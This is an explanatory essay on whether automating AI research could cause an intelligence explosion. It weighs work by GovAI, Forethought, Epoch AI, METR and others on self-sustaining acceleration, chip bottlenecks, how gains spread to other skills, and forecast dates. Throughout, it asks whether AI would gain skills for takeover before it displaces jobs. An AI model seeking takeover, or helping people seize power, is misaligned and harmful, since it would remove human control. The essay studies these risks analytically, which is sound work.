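Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, but developers can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. The research organisation GovAI argues in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automation could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These AI researchers would help build better AI systems, which would be better researchers themselves. GovAI calls the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less.

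*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, divides an intelligence explosion into three stages. In the software stage, AI finds better algorithms for existing chips. In the chip-technology stage, it also designs better chips, and in the chip-production stage it also builds more of them. Software comes first because a company can use a new algorithm almost at once, while a new chip has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build.

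Whether takeover skills or mass job displacement comes first depends on how far AI can advance through software improvements alone. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres while nearly everyone still had a job. Chip production needs builders, machine operators and technicians, so AI could speed it up greatly only by doing much of their work. If AI progress stalls until chip production speeds up, a lot of displacement would come before the most capable systems.

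Dwarkesh Patel expects the software stage to go well. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI recently became superhuman, where great persistence turns up many easy gains that people had missed. The comparison fits work that a computer can measure, such as making a model run faster. It fits less well when researchers choose a direction, since nobody can quickly check the choice.

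### Does automating research take broad skills?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue instead that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning such as writing, calculation or coding. The rest involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies, and an AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs.

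Medical research is a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers and doesn't need tissue samples. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in a year when US unemployment stayed close to 4%. Partial automation of AI research has therefore come before mass job displacement.

Erdil and Barnett's point is stronger for full automation of AI research. AI researchers still supply skills that managers and consultants also need, such as planning, judging evidence and keeping a long project on course. An AI system that had all the skills researchers supply could probably do much of managers' and consultants' work too. Full automation might then come shortly before AI can do most desk jobs, or at about the same time, even if Step 3 fails. Physical jobs would still lag, since AI research involves little physical work.

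They also point out that research is a small part of the economy. By their estimate, research has produced only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988, and the US spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. This is good evidence about where AI will earn the most money, but it doesn't settle what AI companies will automate first, because automating their own research also speeds up their later progress.

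Naam's objection rests on his estimate that benchmark-based forecasts overstate the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents by a factor of 33. He acknowledges that exponential growth shrinks such gaps. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months. At the 19 months per doubling suggested by OpenAI's figures for March and October, they take eight years, so which rate holds matters more than the size of today's gap.

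### Would the acceleration keep itself going?

Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. In simplified notation, their condition is:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The variable e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is more than 1/6.5, meaning that each ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

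Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 4.5 points roughly double it, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. With a larger increase per point, each doubling comes faster than the one before.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 ECI points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported being four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9% per point, well short of 15%. At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower than 9%.

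They call the estimate very rough, and changing one input could reverse the result. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of ten times. Ho's figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, it fits the ECI's history poorly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the model assumes that this raises the ECI as much as an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. On that assumption, tenfold algorithmic progress implies that the ECI rises about 25 points a year. Threefold progress implies about 17, which is much closer to the 14 that Epoch AI has recorded.

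The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to rise as models improve. By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated the gain at about twelvefold in informal polls. If the fourfold and twelvefold answers were comparable, and the models behind them were less than about seven ECI points apart, the latest models would already have passed the threshold. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, so this possibility still needs testing.

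METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with falling short of the threshold, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can accelerate without a self-sustaining loop. Two of the paper's economists, writing for METR, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any of the possible obstacles overwhelming.

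### Easy gains and limited chips

One obstacle is that AI may use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and agents so far have mostly found the easier improvements. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a training run depends on. The rest would limit the total gain, as unautomated tasks do in research, and progress would speed up briefly and then fade unless AI learned to improve those algorithms too.

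Chips are another obstacle because researchers need them to run experiments. Erdil and Barnett think a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but unlikely once experiments are included. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in US manufacturing, a measure of how easily one replaces the other. In the formula used earlier for code and human effort, with equal weights, that estimate implies that unlimited research labour on a fixed stock of chips would make research only about five times as fast. Researchers could still do several years of work in one year before the easy ideas ran out.

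Nobody knows the right value for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Other evidence suggests that better algorithms need more chips to have their full effect. One 2025 estimate found that they made the largest training runs 2.5 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.5 times for small runs. METR saw no shortage at Anthropic that would stop progress within a year, but most of its best evidence is secret.

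### Would the gains reach other skills?

Writing on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts for the sake of argument that AI could rapidly improve itself at mathematics and coding, and asks how many dimensions intelligence has. If it consists mainly of a few ways of learning to learn, an AI that masters them could pick up nearly any job, but if it consists of many separate abilities, developers have to work on each one. He notes that a nation which trained its students only in mathematics and gave its most important jobs to the best of them might do quite well, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily.

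He doubts that the same is true of AI. He thinks smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply a large inherited stock of abilities faster and more reliably. An AI trained on mathematics wouldn't have that stock for most jobs, so he expects even explosive progress in AI coding and mathematics to take decades to spread through the economy. That prediction includes both the time AI needs to learn the work and the time firms need to start using it, but only the learning time affects when AI acquires the skills.

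Models learn a lot of general knowledge from text, so Hanson's picture of a narrow mathematician is too simple. But that knowledge hasn't been enough for AI to run a shop well.

Cunningham and colleagues build Hanson's distinction into their model. They separate "narrow" skills, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" skills, which produce economic value elsewhere. Only narrow skills feed back into research, so they can accelerate while broad skills hardly do. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with rapid gains in software, mathematics, games and perhaps computational chemistry. But they write that the gains might spread if a narrow system, while trying to score higher on benchmarks, discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning on the job. Such an algorithm would help with almost every lagging skill at once.

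In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka expects a sudden change outside AI research once companies turn to other work, but he doubts that everything will improve without separate effort. He expects reinforcement learning to carry over somewhat to untrained tasks at some point, but less than training on internet text did, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another.

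Even with targeted training, the time needed for real-world practice may limit progress. Suppose a skill takes one year of research and two years of collecting data from homes or workplaces. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the total only from 3 years to 2.1. Skills that AI can practise on a computer, such as preparing accounts, could catch up much sooner than robotics or managing people.

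### Dates and probabilities

Forecasters who expect a fast spread moved their dates much earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

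By November, the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, in 2027 unless companies or governments slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team's members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They therefore expect the spread from research to other desk work to take months. But Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

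| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor on its own | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by METR, August 2025 | Effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
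| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do literally everything people do remotely | About 30 years |

Erdil gave his estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Tamay Besiroglu put the date about 20% sooner. Both spoke before the 2026 jumps in coding and hacking. The survey is also old. METR has since estimated a doubling at one company, which makes the survey's low odds look too low, though the survey asked about a different measure.

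Several forecasts from late 2026 share a weakness in that they changed largely because of one report with most of its best evidence removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. According to the magazine, most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years. In June, Anthropic wrote that an AI system able to design and develop its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable.

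### What order does each view imply?

| View | What AI becomes able to do | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Research, takeover skills and desk work within months of each other | Takeover could come first, because firms adopt slowly |
| Paleka | Research first, then other work abruptly, a year or two later | Takeover skills, by a short margin |
| Cunningham and colleagues, narrow case | Software and mathematics far ahead of most work | Takeover, but only if it needs few broad skills |
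| Hanson | Mathematics and coding first, most jobs over decades | Neither soon |
| Erdil and Barnett | Most ordinary jobs, then full automation of research | Displacement |

These orderings are inferences, since none of the sources in the table was written to compare takeover with job displacement across the whole economy. If strength in AI research spread quickly to other skills, AI would gain the skills for takeover and for displacing workers closer together in time. The takeover and the displacement could still happen far apart, because firms adopt AI slowly.

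If Erdil and Barnett are right, workers and voters would see several waves of job loss before AI transformed science. They expect this to change public opinion profoundly. A government might then restrict AI before any system could threaten it, but companies would already have given many AI systems control of much of the economy.

In the narrow case, AI might remain superhuman at hacking and mathematics but poor at strategy. Such a system could do great damage without being able to take lasting control, though people directing it might still be able to seize power.

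### What evidence would separate the views?

The most useful test is whether models improve at skills that nobody trained them for. Evaluators could secretly write new tasks from jobs that AI companies don't sell tools for, and give them to successive models. If the odds of success rose as fast as on coding tasks, Hanson would probably be wrong about the dimensions of intelligence. If the odds rose only after a company began working on that kind of job, Paleka's account would look better than the fast view.

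Existing results don't settle whether strength in AI research would spread quickly to other work, because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its models on. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic marketed mainly for software engineering, hardly beat a smaller model on business cases. The next Fable models gained more in office work than in coding, but Anthropic may have trained them for office work. If newer models needed fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job, that would be clearer evidence of general learning, especially if they kept what they learned.

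Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much research AI adds when the number of chips stays fixed. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of research labour and computing power, or run the experiment more cheaply with AI workers. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Companies could also publish what share of their technical advances came from AI, and whether these were gains in running speed or new model designs. New designs would be stronger evidence for a lasting acceleration, because they are harder to verify than speed gains and may have more room to improve.

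Erdil and Barnett's predicted order is the easiest to test with public data. It would be wrong if an AI company handed its planning and choice of research directions over to AI while employment elsewhere stayed normal and AI still couldn't do most ordinary jobs. It would look right if AI approached human standards on tests of whole office jobs while people still had to choose the research directions.
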